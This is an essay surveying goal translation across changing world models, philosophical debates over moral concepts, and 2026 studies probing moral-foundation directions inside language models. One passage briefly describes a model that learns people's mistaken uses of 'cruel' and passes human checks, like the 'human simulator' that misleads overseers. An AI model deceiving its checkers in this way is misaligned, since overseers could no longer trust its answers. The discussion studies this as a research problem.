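Knowing that "cruelty" includes A doesn't determine what an agent should do when its model changes. De Blanc proposed a way to translate a goal as well as a category. His method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state determines the probability of each sensor reading.

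The goal is a utility function U₀, which assigns a value to each state of the old model. To carry it over, de Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is allowed to be uncertain, so φᵢⱼ is the probability that new state j corresponds to old state i. The value of new state j is then the average

U₁(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U₀(i).

To choose φ, he also looks for a map ψ from old states to new ones. Translating a new state into the old model with φ, predicting the result of an action there and translating back with ψ should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. In symbols, ψT₀φ should be close to T₁ for every action, where T₀ and T₁ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states after that action in the old and new models. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings after translation. De Blanc adds up the errors,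 using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The search started from random maps and improved them step by step. It stopped at different answers on different runs, and the best of ten gave this φ:

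| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right end gets a value of 1 and every other square gets 0, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end. This is a small case of what Arbital calls utility rebinding. For the agent that makes diamonds, a good map would translate each state with a six-proton nucleus at some location into the old state with a carbon atom at that location.

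The result is less clear if the goal was to stand on the third square. The same map then gives the new squares the values 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The third square in the old corridor was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the new corridor, those descriptions fit two different squares, with values of 0.496 and 1 respectively. The programmers might have meant either, and neither model contains information that would show which.

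The method can also turn a goal into its opposite. Suppose the old and new models both include a lamp that is always on or always off, and that the agent can neither see nor affect. Swapping "on" and "off" in the map doesn't change any prediction, so the total error stays the same, and an agent that wanted the lamp on might end up wanting it off. The labels "on" and "off" can't prevent this, because De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models. In practice, people often care about things that an agent's sensors don't reveal, such as whether someone is suffering in private, although few of these are as isolated as the lamp.

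Another problem is that φ has to translate every new state into old ones. If the agent discovers a door out of the corridor, the states outside must get their values from squares inside the corridor, because φ cannot mark a state as new.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies. A model with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, so a map between two such models would have about 10¹⁸ entries. He also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change, if the two models use different time steps or if their states vary continuously. His search for a translation isn't guaranteed to find the intended one. The theorem about natural latents guarantees that a translation exists under certain conditions, but it doesn't provide the translation.

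The difficulty of the translation depends partly on granularity, the level of detail at which a model describes things. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* distinguishes three situations. In simple reduction, each old category has a definition in the new terms, as carbon does in nuclear physics. With multiple realizability, many different arrangements can make up the same thing, as coins, paper and entries in a bank's computer can all be money. A map like φ can handle this by sending many new states to one old state, but it needs a rule for recognising arrangements nobody has listed. With incommensurability, the new model has no counterpart for the old category.

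Some changes don't involve granularity. The thesis mentions a pointing finger, which is neutral in some cultures and very insulting in others. An agent could describe the gesture in the same detail in both places and still need to treat it differently. The thesis also discusses goals that turn out to have no object, such as finding one's sister when one has no sister. A translation that always found a counterpart would be wrong in that case.

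### Matching interventions as well as observations

De Blanc's method compares what two models predict after the agent acts in the world. Causal abstraction also compares what happens when someone changes the inside of a system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define when a detailed system, such as a neural network, carries out a simpler computation. They require a translation τ from the network's states to the simple model's states and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the simple model. For every intervention i that ω covers, the two have to agree:

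τ(result of the network after i) = result of the simple model after ω(i).

Their example is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It computes whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers are the same. A small neural network computes the same thing, and two of its neurons have equal activations exactly when the first two inputs match.

Suppose the inputs are 0, 0, 1, 0. The first two match and the last two don't, so the two answers differ and the circuit's output is "no". A researcher replaces the activations of the two neurons with those from a run in which the first two inputs were 1 and 0. In the circuit, this corresponds to changing the first answer to "no", which makes both answers "no" and the output "yes". The network's output changes in the same way, even though its inputs are still 0, 0, 1, 0. A probe on the two neurons could have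 shown that they carry the first answer, but the intervention also shows that the network uses it as the circuit does.

This could help decide between features that are active on the same texts. If A stands for a kind of cruelty, increasing it while the model reads about a prank should make the model more likely to conclude that the victim deserves an apology, but shouldn't change its answer about when the prank happened. A feature for violence might be active on the same 25 texts but have different effects. However, people have to supply the test with a simple account of what follows from an act being cruel.

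Matching also requires limits on the translation. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that stores whether the first two inputs match and then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It has no separate component for whether the last two match, but this can be worked out from the stored and final answers, which agree exactly when the last two inputs match. A translation that combines these two values therefore turns the second circuit into the first, and interventions match as well if changing both values together counts as one intervention. Whether the second circuit has a category for the last two inputs matching depends on which translations and interventions we allow.

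Geiger and colleagues warn that lax rules for translation can lead researchers to claim too much about what a system represents. With a complicated enough translation, a researcher might "find" cruelty in a network that doesn't use that category. Restricting the search to single directions, as a linear probe does, prevents some of these errors but could miss categories that a network stores in another way. Geiger and colleagues think the best way to approach such questions is to look at generalisation and prediction.

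### Categories without an agreed reference

Researchers can measure the precision and recall of ontology matching programs because people have already decided which correspondences are correct. For anatomy, experts can check whether a mouse's organ is the counterpart of a human one. But people disagree about correspondences even for conferences. In one version of the OAEI's conference reference, each correspondence is scored by the fraction of people who agreed with it. When the organisers counted only correspondences with a score of at least 0.5 as correct, the program ALIN's precision fell from 66% to 61% and its recall rose from 70% to 81%.

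Asking people for help works only if their answers are good. In another OAEI test, ALIN could question a simulated user. On the conference ontologies, a user who was always right raised its F-measure from 0.665 to 0.79. A user who was wrong 20% of the time lowered it to 0.635, and one who was wrong 30% of the time lowered it to 0.574. But when the organisers scored ALIN against that last user's own answers, including the mistakes, it got 0.842, so to that user it would have seemed better than a program that had learned from perfect answers.

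In that test, the organisers knew which answers were mistakes because they had put them there, but nobody has a list like that for cruelty. Suppose a second group of people thinks that only physical violence counts as cruelty, and labels exactly the 25 texts on which feature A is active. A's recall rises from 0.625 to 1, so A is now equivalent to "cruelty" instead of included in it, although the model hasn't changed. Matching can show that A fits the second group's category better than the first's, but whoever sets the model's goal still has to choose between the two categories.

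## Are moral categories the kind of thing a model could find in its data?

If one group counts only physical violence as cruelty and another counts humiliation too, they may mean different things by the word, or one group may be wrong about what cruelty is. If there is a fact about what cruelty is, a model might find that category in its data, as it might find the categories of gold or water. If there isn't, it can learn at most how each group uses the word.

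The answer may differ between moral words. Philosophers call *good*, *bad*, *right* and *wrong* thin concepts, because someone who uses them evaluates a thing and conveys hardly anything else about it. *Cruel*, *brave* and *tactful* are thick concepts, which also give some idea of what the thing is like. In an example from *Thick Evaluation* (Kirchin, 2017), someone learns more about how Maddy treats people from hearing that she is wicked than from hearing that she is bad.

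Pain, person and consent matter morally, but they are mainly descriptive categories, though not simple ones. A hospital can record whether a patient signed a form, but whether she consented also depends on whether she understood it and could have refused. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) argues that "person" and "human" each have a morally loaded sense and a plainer one. A model might therefore have a category that matches only one sense of "person".

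Kirchin doubts that a sharp line separates evaluative from descriptive concepts. He thinks a large grey area lies between them, and suggests that even "macabre" and "grotesque" may count as evaluative. A learner that has only neutral descriptions is therefore an idealisation, and ordinary text is nothing like its data. Asking what such a learner could find is still useful, because it shows how much a model has to get from the record of people's evaluations.

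### Goodness as a natural kind

The most optimistic answer comes from Boyd (1988), who argues in *How to Be a Moral Realist* that goodness could be a homeostatic property cluster, as he thinks a biological species is. He introduces the idea with health. No list of conditions defines health, medical theory sometimes settles doubtful cases in surprising ways, and some cases have no answer even when all the facts are known. Suppose researchers comparing two treatments had to decide which of two patients was healthier, and medical theory couldn't settle it. They would choose a rule that favoured neither treatment. Boyd takes this as a sign that the rule would be artificial, since a natural category is supposed to favour some conclusions over others.

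Boyd's account of goodness starts from human needs. Some are physical, and others probably include friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. The things that satisfy these needs tend to support one another when people have them in moderation, and mechanisms such as mutual respect, democracy and access to education help keep them together. Boyd defines goodness as this cluster and the mechanisms that sustain it, and an action is good to the extent that it promotes either. He compares morality to car design, where economy, comfort and performance conflict at the extremes but a good engineer can combine them.

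"Good" can refer to the cluster only if the cluster influences how people use the word. Boyd's rule is that a term refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. The rule allows a lot of error. Seventeenth-century chemists who believed in corpuscles were wrong about almost everything except that stable particles determine a substance's chemical properties, but that one correct belief was enough for chemists to build on. Boyd claims only that moral realism is plausible, and he acknowledges that his version rests on optimistic claims about people.

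If Boyd is right, a learner with only neutral descriptions of human lives could find the cluster, because knowing about people's friendships and freedom would help it predict their health. But it would also find other self-sustaining clusters. Wealth, armed force and obedience reinforce one another too, and the descriptions would not label one cluster goodness and the other tyranny. A record of people's evaluations would supply the labels. The learner might then be able to correct some of those evaluations. If people call a custom harmless and the descriptions show that it ruins their health and friendships, his account implies that they are mistaken.

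The goods also have to occur together in the data. Boyd mentions cultures where only some classes had the leisure to produce and enjoy art. In records from such a society, one class's goods may depend on another class's labour, and a learner could learn a category closer to "what is good for the upper class".

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's story of Twin Earth into an objection to theories like Boyd's. In Putnam's version, if an Earthling says "water is H2O" and a twin says "water is not H2O", both are right, because they are talking about different liquids. The moral version runs as follows:

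1. Suppose that on Earth, the property that regulates people's use of "right" is producing the most happiness overall.
2. On Moral Twin Earth a different property regulates its use, such as respecting each person's rights.
3. The word has the same practical role in both places. People use it to decide what to do, usually act on their judgements and regard them as especially important.
4. A causal theory of reference then implies that the two populations refer to different properties. If an Earthling says that it is right to push a man off a bridge to save five others, and a twin says that it isn't, both are correct and they do not disagree.
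5. But they clearly seem to disagree.
6. So the property that regulates people's use of a moral word does not determine what the word refers to.

Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, replies that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to this, because it includes an epistemic condition on reference. A word refers to a property only if the property causes people to use the word and their use of it gives them a way of finding out about the property. Steps 1 and 2 establish the second condition only if "regulates" already includes it. Horgan and Timmons could add to their story that each population is steadily learning more about its own property, but then it is less obvious that the two populations are discussing the same thing.

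The objection may also be weaker for some moral words than for others. A later version targets theories that define moral value by people's responses. Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, argues that this version fails against theories that define more basic notions, such as harm and benefit, in the same way, and that these notions could be building blocks for a moral theory. That is a reason to look for "harm" in a model before "wrong".

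Other philosophers accept step 5 and explain it by saying that some properties are easier to refer to than others. David Lewis held that properties marking real divisions in the world are more eligible to be the meanings of words, which would explain why "green" means green instead of grue. Philosophers call a highly eligible property a reference magnet. If one moral property were far more eligible than the alternatives, "right" could refer to it on both planets, even if people's use of the word fitted another property slightly better. At least one population would then be making mistakes about what is right.

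This reply needs a reason to think that any moral property is so eligible. Physics doesn't provide one, since maximising happiness looks no more basic than respecting rights. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, derives the stability of "wrong" from radical interpretation and assumptions about which actions and attitudes are in fact reasonable. According to radical interpretation, people's words and thoughts mean whatever makes the best sense of those people. Suppose it is reasonable to blame people only for acts that are wrong. An interpreter who sees a population using some word to decide whom to blame then has a reason to translate it as "wrong", even if they apply it to different acts than we do.

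A model trained to predict what Earthlings call right would learn the property in step 1, and one trained on the twins' text would learn the property in step 2. A model trained on both would learn both, as it would with the florist's and the botanist's lilies. Its training data would also contain evidence that the two populations use the word for the same purposes. To infer a single shared meaning from that evidence, the model would need either a built-in preference for the eligible property or, on Williams's account, some prior grasp of what is reasonable, and it would get neither from predicting when people use the word.

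*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) accepts that communities with different evaluative terms could all be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. That leaves the question of whose concepts to consult when deciding what to do. Someone setting a model's goal would face this question even with a complete theory of reference.

### Shapelessness

Horgan and Timmons allow that some property regulates people's use of a moral word. In 1981 John McDowell suggested that the things a moral word applies to might have nothing in common that anyone could state in neutral terms. Philosophers now call this shapelessness.

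Most philosophers agree that the evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative, meaning that two acts can't differ in whether they are cruel without also differing in some non-evaluative way. McDowell pointed out that this requires very little. Suppose the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions describe every act completely. There are then about a million possible descriptions, and supervenience requires only that acts with the same description get the same verdict. A table filled in by flipping a coin for each description would satisfy it, and someone who had memorised 10,000 entries would still have to guess the rest.

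McDowell thought that cruel acts do belong together, but perhaps only from an evaluative point of view. The philosopher Margaret Little points out that it might be cruel to kick a dog, tease somebody who is easily hurt or leave a friend off a guest list by mistake, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. Kirchin describes a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but it can be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing the chocolate might be kinder after all if somebody has just hurt her feelings. Such complications seem to have no natural end. If so, an outsider who knew which acts the insiders call kind, but didn't share or try to understand their concern, could not reliably judge new cases.

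McDowell argued against philosophers who held that values are not real features of the world. On their view, a person who calls an act cruel detects a neutral feature of the act and has an attitude to that feature. Olle Blomberg, who has reconstructed McDowell's argument, explains that these philosophers need an account like this to treat moral discussion as rational. If no neutral feature matches the word "cruel", the attitude is not a consistent response to anything.

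*Shapelessness in Context* (Väyrynen, 2014) finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. McDowell himself claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. People struggle to define "cruel", which is some evidence for shapelessness, but there could also be a pattern that is too complicated to put into words.

### The finite learner

Jackson, Pettit and Smith emphasise in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) how much moral judgement depends on descriptive information. For example, we hear that somebody broke a promise and judge it wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life and judge it right, but when we learn that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again.

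They argue that the acts we call right must share some pattern at the descriptive level, because we can learn the word from only a limited number of examples and yet we apply it to new ones. The best explanation is that we have picked up something the examples have in common. The pattern may be enormously complicated, or a disjunction such as "has F1 or F2 or F3". Without any pattern, they add, it would be incredible that people apply the word so consistently.

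Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends shapelessness against this argument. He says that nobody has identified the supposed pattern, and that if it is enormously complicated, somebody needs to explain how we learn it. He also points to other accounts of how people learn concepts. According to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, we learn what typical members are like, which is why people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. Others think that we learn defaults, such as "birds fly", and when to set them aside.

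For a statistical learner, these accounts imply most of what Jackson and his co-authors need. Tsu gives an example in which two games share the feature F1, one of these shares F2 with a third game, and the third shares F3 with a fourth. No feature is common to all four games, but each game has at least one of the three, so a linear classifier that counts the features and requires at least one will accept them all. Similarity to a typical case is also a pattern of this kind. A philosopher may deny that such a pattern is a real commonality, but it is enough for a learner to classify new games, as long as they also have at least one of the features.

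Tsu's other examples are harder for Jackson and his co-authors to answer. People apply "jade" consistently to jadeite and nephrite, two minerals with different structures and chemical compositions. Tsu argues that whether these count as similar depends on the metric of similarity, just as the results of clustering do. He also describes an adult who dances in a colourful costume in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see an act of filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such dances, notice what they have in common and still not know why they are called filial piety. On McDowell's view, the foreigner lacks the locals' form of life, their shared sense of what matters and what resembles what.

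A model trained only on recordings of the dances would be in the foreigner's position. A model trained on Chinese text would also have data on when people praise filial piety and when they call it excessive. McDowell could say that such a model had learned the locals' outlook, or a good imitation of it. The model's success would not refute him, because he claimed only that there need not be a pattern in the acts themselves. It would show that a learner can learn the pattern in people's responses without having human concerns.

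Jackson and his co-authors were arguing against particularism, the view that no general principles connect descriptive features with moral verdicts. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Jonathan Dancy replied that we can learn moral concepts from examples even if the examples lack the kind of similarity that principles would require. He has suggested that neural networks could help explain how. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* presents simple networks that classify moral cases and uses them to question this suggestion. It emphasises standards short and simple enough for a person to survey. A pattern spread over billions of weights might satisfy Jackson and his co-authors but be far too long for anyone to read as a principle. The moral category would then be in the model but hard to locate or check.

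### Five accounts of "tactful"

How much an outsider can learn about a thick concept depends on how its evaluative and descriptive sides are related. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) describes four ways of analysing "tactful" into goodness plus something neutral, and compares them with the view that no such analysis is possible.

| What makes an act tactful | What an outsider could learn from neutral descriptions |
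| --- | --- |
| It has a neutral property T, and anything with T is good because of it | The whole category, by learning to recognise T |
| It has T and is good because of it, but no rule settles when T makes an act good | That tactful acts have T, but not which acts with T are tactful |
| It has neutral properties of a certain sort that make anything with them good, but the word's meaning doesn't specify which | The whole category in principle, though this is very unlikely |
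| It is good because of properties of a certain sort, but these have no neutral pattern | Only the general sort |
| No neutral pattern unites tactful acts, and calling them tactful is not a way of calling them good | At most the general sort |

The general category for tactful acts might be "to do with other people's feelings", but Roberts shows why it is hard to be more specific. Either staying in a conversation or leaving it can be tactful. Interrupting is usually impolite, but it may be tactful if it stops somebody from making an embarrassing mistake.

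The usual argument that thick concepts can't be separated into description and evaluation is that an outsider could not learn to apply them. Roberts shows that this argument refutes only the account in the top row. To rule out all four analyses, a philosopher has to claim both that tactful acts share no neutral pattern (shapelessness) and that "tactful" evaluates an act without calling it good. Roberts sets out what this position requires but does not try to prove shapelessness.

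These accounts make different predictions about a learner that has neutral descriptions of many acts and a list of the tactful ones. If the learner could reliably identify new tactful acts, that would be evidence of a neutral pattern. A human outsider's failure to do so is weak evidence against one, because people have limited time and memory, while a model could study millions of cases. The test would be hard to run because someone would have to describe the acts without words such as "embarrassing" and "mistake", which are already partly evaluative.

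### Are other words just as shapeless?

It may be impossible to say what all cruel acts have in common without using "cruel" or a word close to it. Väyrynen argues that even if "cruel" is shapeless in this way, that has nothing to do with its being evaluative. "Painful" may be shapeless too, and he does not count it as evaluative. He suspects that "horse" and "red" are also shapeless. In biology, the terms for an organism's structures may pick out things that no description of genes and cells would group together, since a structure sometimes develops the same way after a gene is removed.

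If he is right, the difficulty of defining "cruel" is no reason to expect a model to learn it less well than "painful" or "horse". Children learn "horse" without a definition, and so could a model. The remaining difference is that people who disagree about whether an act is cruel have no equivalent of the biologist who can usually tell them whether an animal is a horse.

Some apparent shapelessness also comes from ignoring context. People can correctly call both a redwood and a bumblebee old even if their ages are very different. Väyrynen thinks many evaluative words have a clear neutral pattern once the context is fixed. For example, selfishness might mean preferring one's own happiness to a larger gain for other people, where the context determines how much larger that gain must be.

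Suppose putting your own happiness first is selfish when others would have gained at least 3 units more than you among close friends, or at least 10 more among strangers. If they would have gained 5 more, the act is selfish among friends but not among strangers. In data that omitted the relationship, the same act would appear under both labels, and a learner might find no pattern in the word's use. With the relationship included, it would need to learn only two thresholds. Words such as "morally good" depend on several qualities at once, and people disagree about how to weigh them. Väyrynen thinks such words could still follow a neutral pattern in contexts where the relevant qualities and their weights are settled.

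### How people use a word and what it rightly applies to

Shapelessness is a claim about the things a word *correctly* applies to, as Väyrynen points out, but the argument about outsiders concerns the things insiders apply it to, and insiders can be wrong. He sets this possibility aside by assuming that the insiders in these examples are right. That is fair in a debate about concepts, but the designers of an AI system can't assume it.

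Suppose people apply "cruel" correctly 95% of the time, and their errors all come from overlooking cruelty to one kind of animal. A model that learned their use of the word perfectly would make the same errors, and people who checked its answers would agree with every one, including the 5% that were wrong. The model would be doing what the human simulator does in the example of the diamond in the vault. Perfect use of a word could even mislead designers about thin concepts such as "wrong". As the philosopher Simon Blackburn put it, "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused", so someone can understand "wrong" perfectly well and still have terrible values.

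On Boyd's account, a model could use facts about human needs to learn more about goodness than how people use the word. He thinks people could see how deeply wrong slavery was only after the first experiments with democracy. A model trained on text from before then would have predicted, correctly, that most writers accepted slavery. But its training text might also have described what slavery did to the people who endured it, and on Boyd's view those descriptions were evidence about goodness regardless of what the writers thought.

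McDowell's account offers no neutral facts of this kind to check the insiders against. But insiders argue with one another, notice inconsistencies and withdraw judgements, as in the example of the broken promise. A model could learn from its data which considerations lead people to change their minds. That would be better evidence of what a word rightly applies to than a count of people's first judgements, although people also change their minds for bad reasons.

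The two groups that disagree about cruelty might both accept that humiliation can do as much lasting damage as a beating. If the group that had counted only violence as cruel then changed its mind, a model that had learned about this damage could have anticipated the change. If both groups knew all the facts and still disagreed, Boyd would allow that the case may have no answer, as with some questions about who is healthier. More data about how either group uses the word would not settle the disagreement.

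## What have studies of moral concepts inside language models found?

Two detailed studies from 2026 looked for moral categories inside language models. They chose their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues developed to describe what people moralise about. The theory holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns, each linked to a different problem in human evolution. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and proponents later added liberty.

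The theory also predicts that these concerns fall into two sets. Care, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" foundations, which hold groups together, and conservatives tend to give them more weight than liberals do. But *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites cross-cultural research in which, even among people, no single grouping of the foundations held in every society.

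Other psychologists divide morality differently. According to the theory of dyadic morality, which Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray defend, moral judgements are largely based on perceived harm. On this view, someone who condemns flag burning sees it as hurting somebody. Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation has seven domains, including helping one's family, returning favours and respecting other people's property. If a man steals his neighbour's bicycle, the theft would probably count as unfairness in the theory described above, as harm in dyadic morality and as a property violation in Curry's theory.

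### Five directions in 14 models

Yu's team studied seven pairs of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version post-trained to be an assistant.

They built their directions from vignettes, one-sentence scenes such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. Psychologists wrote the original set, and a language model added more in the same style, which experts reviewed. There were a little over 200 vignettes per foundation, plus 216 that described breaches of ordinary social norms. The direction for care is the mean activation on the care vignettes minus the mean activation on the social-norm ones.

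To test whether the directions work on ordinary writing, the researchers ran the models on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation. Posts labelled "care" should score higher on the care direction than non-moral posts. The researchers measured the gap with a standardised Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match those in the other, divided by the spread within the groups.

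In the base models the distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority had the highest median (0.39) and loyalty the lowest (0.24). These gaps are modest, although Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as highly separable. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed, a distance of 0.39 means the two distributions overlap by about 85%, and the best cut-off would sort only 58% of posts correctly. Given one authority post and one non-moral post, the median base model scored the authority post higher 61% of the time. For loyalty it was 56%. These figures are probably a little high, because for each model and foundation the researchers reported the layer where the gap on these same posts was widest.

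Every base model already had all five gaps, so post-training did not create them, but it did change their size. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap for care grew by 0.35, and in Mistral-7B the gap for sanctity grew by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B all five gaps shrank, by between 0.09 and 0.34. The comparison is somewhat biased toward finding smaller gaps after post-training, because it uses the layer that was best for the base model.

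Post-training also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. In the 8B base model, the posts for a foundation scored lower than the non-moral posts in 33% of layers, averaged over the five foundations. In the 8B assistant, this happened in 4% of layers. For the 70B model, the share fell from 25% to 3%.

### A shared moral component

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how the six directions relate to one another. If they all pointed the same way, the model would detect moral content without distinguishing between kinds of it. If they were all at right angles, the model would represent the foundations as unrelated.

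The study used OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI trains and publishes in full. For each foundation, it trained a probe to tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic, all written by a language model. Each probe was trained on only 32 pairs, few enough for a linear probe to fit any labels, so it has to be judged on new sentences. The probes got nearly all of the 16 held-out sentences right, but even a perfect score on 16 would be compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

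The average cosine between two foundations' directions was 0.26 in the middle of the smallest model, an angle of about 75 degrees. Each direction can be pictured as a part common to all six plus a part of its own, with the common part making up 26% of the squared length. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, so they were almost exactly at right angles.

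This shows that the method doesn't produce the common part, but it is weaker evidence that the common part is *moral*. Tense, number and topic have little to do with each other, whereas the foundations are related. Other related categories, such as six kinds of illness, might also share a component. The paper points out that moral sentences are also emotionally charged, and that it didn't test six kinds of emotional content against matched neutral sentences.

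The component shared by the moral foundations appeared early in training. At the start, the average cosine between the foundations' directions was 0.06 and the probes were no more accurate than chance. By step 5,000, the cosine had risen to 0.34 and probe accuracy to 97%. Over the next 31,000 steps, the cosine fell to 0.29, so the directions became slightly less similar.

The study also covered dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which pits care against authority. The study used 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, and a new probe for each pair. Each new probe's direction overlapped only slightly with the plane of the two foundations' own directions. On average, that plane accounted for 12% of the new direction, compared with 4% for the planes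 of unrelated foundations. If the model represented a dilemma like the nurse's simply as care plus authority, the new direction would lie entirely in the plane.

The paper suggests that the other 88% represents the conflict itself, but it could also reflect the style of the texts or noise in the estimated directions. The foundation sentences are plain statements and the dilemmas are short narratives, and the paper attributes much of the difference to style. When Reblitz-Richardson estimated the same foundation from two independent sets of texts in a 7B model, the two directions had a cosine of at most 0.21, so one accounted for at most about 4% of the other. The second set had only five vignettes per foundation, which must explain part of the disagreement. In the same model, the two components accounted for 9% of a dilemma. Since two estimates of *care* overlap so little, an overlap of 9%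 or 12% is weak evidence about how a model represents dilemmas.

### Individualizing and binding

Neither study found the predicted split between individualizing and binding foundations. Reblitz-Richardson's test could not have found it at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The test compared the predicted grouping with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten ways, so the p-value would have been 0.10 even if the predicted grouping had fitted best. The p-values in the smallest model were between 0.40 and 0.80, which is no evidence for the split but doesn't rule out a weak one.

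Yu's team measured how far apart posts on different moral foundations were in 14 language models. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity stood apart from the rest in 12. Roughly, care and sanctity were each on their own, with fairness, loyalty and authority in between.

Reblitz-Richardson reports that care and sanctity fall into the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers, which seems to differ from the other study's results. But the cosines for layer 7 of the smallest model look much like that study's.

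| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

Loyalty and authority are again the closest pair, and fairness is again closer to authority than to care. Yu's team left out liberty, and the remaining five foundations can be divided into a pair and a trio in ten ways. The division that best fits these cosines puts care with sanctity, and fairness with loyalty and authority. The average cosine is 0.045 higher within those groups than between them. The predicted split is second, with a difference of 0.041. With 32 training pairs per foundation, the 0.004 gap between the two splits is too small to read much into.

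The two studies mostly agree, and their apparent conflict over sanctity probably comes from method. A clustering tree must group every foundation with others, so it can pair two that aren't much alike just because both are far from three closely grouped ones. Differences between the models are a less likely cause, since the same pattern appears in base models and assistants from several companies. Yu and colleagues think fairness, loyalty and authority are close because pretraining and post-training both reward compliance. Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo models had no post-training.

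The split also might not appear in this kind of data, because the split describes which concerns the same people tend to endorse, whereas the angle between two directions depends on how similar the texts are. A model could encode the fact that people who value loyalty also tend to value sanctity, and still represent betrayal and contamination very differently.

One of Yu's experiments comes closer to testing the survey pattern. The researchers steered each model away from authority and toward care, then gave it a different questionnaire, based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. Scores for benevolence and concern for all people should rise, and scores for tradition and conformity should fall. The scores moved as predicted in 64 of 84 cases, compared with about 42 expected by chance. The cases aren't independent, because several of the scores overlap, and results varied a lot between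 models. Every prediction held in four models, and none held in the Mistral base model. The prediction about political ideology held only in those four of the 14 models.

### When the categories come from a theory

Yu and colleagues interpret their results as support for several moral foundations over a single dimension of harm. I don't think this follows, because vignettes about betrayal and contamination differ in subject, so a model would separate them whichever theory was right. What Reblitz-Richardson's six directions share might even be perceived harm. A fairer test would build a direction for perceived harm, remove it from the activations, and check whether posts about each foundation could still be identified. Researchers could also build directions for Curry's seven domains from the same texts and compare how well the foundations and the domains predict a model's judgements. If both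 worked equally well, the success of either wouldn't be much evidence of how the model itself divides up morality.

Attempts to find moral categories without supplying a list have so far not recovered them. Reblitz-Richardson clustered the 7B model's activations on moral sentences and compared the clusters with the foundations. The best layer scored 0.032 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a similar failure with 6,637 questions from ten domains. In Llama-3.1-8B, k-means separated yes-or-no questions from open-ended ones, and narrow factual topics from broad policy ones. Yet supervised probes detected values in the same model fairly well, with an F-measure of 0.78.

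These results show that someone who didn't already have "care" in mind would be unlikely to find it this way. The models could still have moral categories, since most of the distance between two texts comes from their format and subject. Dictionary learning might do better because it isn't limited to the largest differences. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) proposes, as future work, using it to look for moral tendencies that don't match traditional ethical categories.

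Even when researchers supply a list, what they find also depends on the texts they use. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that a single dataset of moral stories yields one dominant moral direction, which accounts for 7.5% of the variation between moral and neutral versions. To get beyond this single direction, the researchers combined directions from three datasets, one each of stories, fables and everyday judgements.

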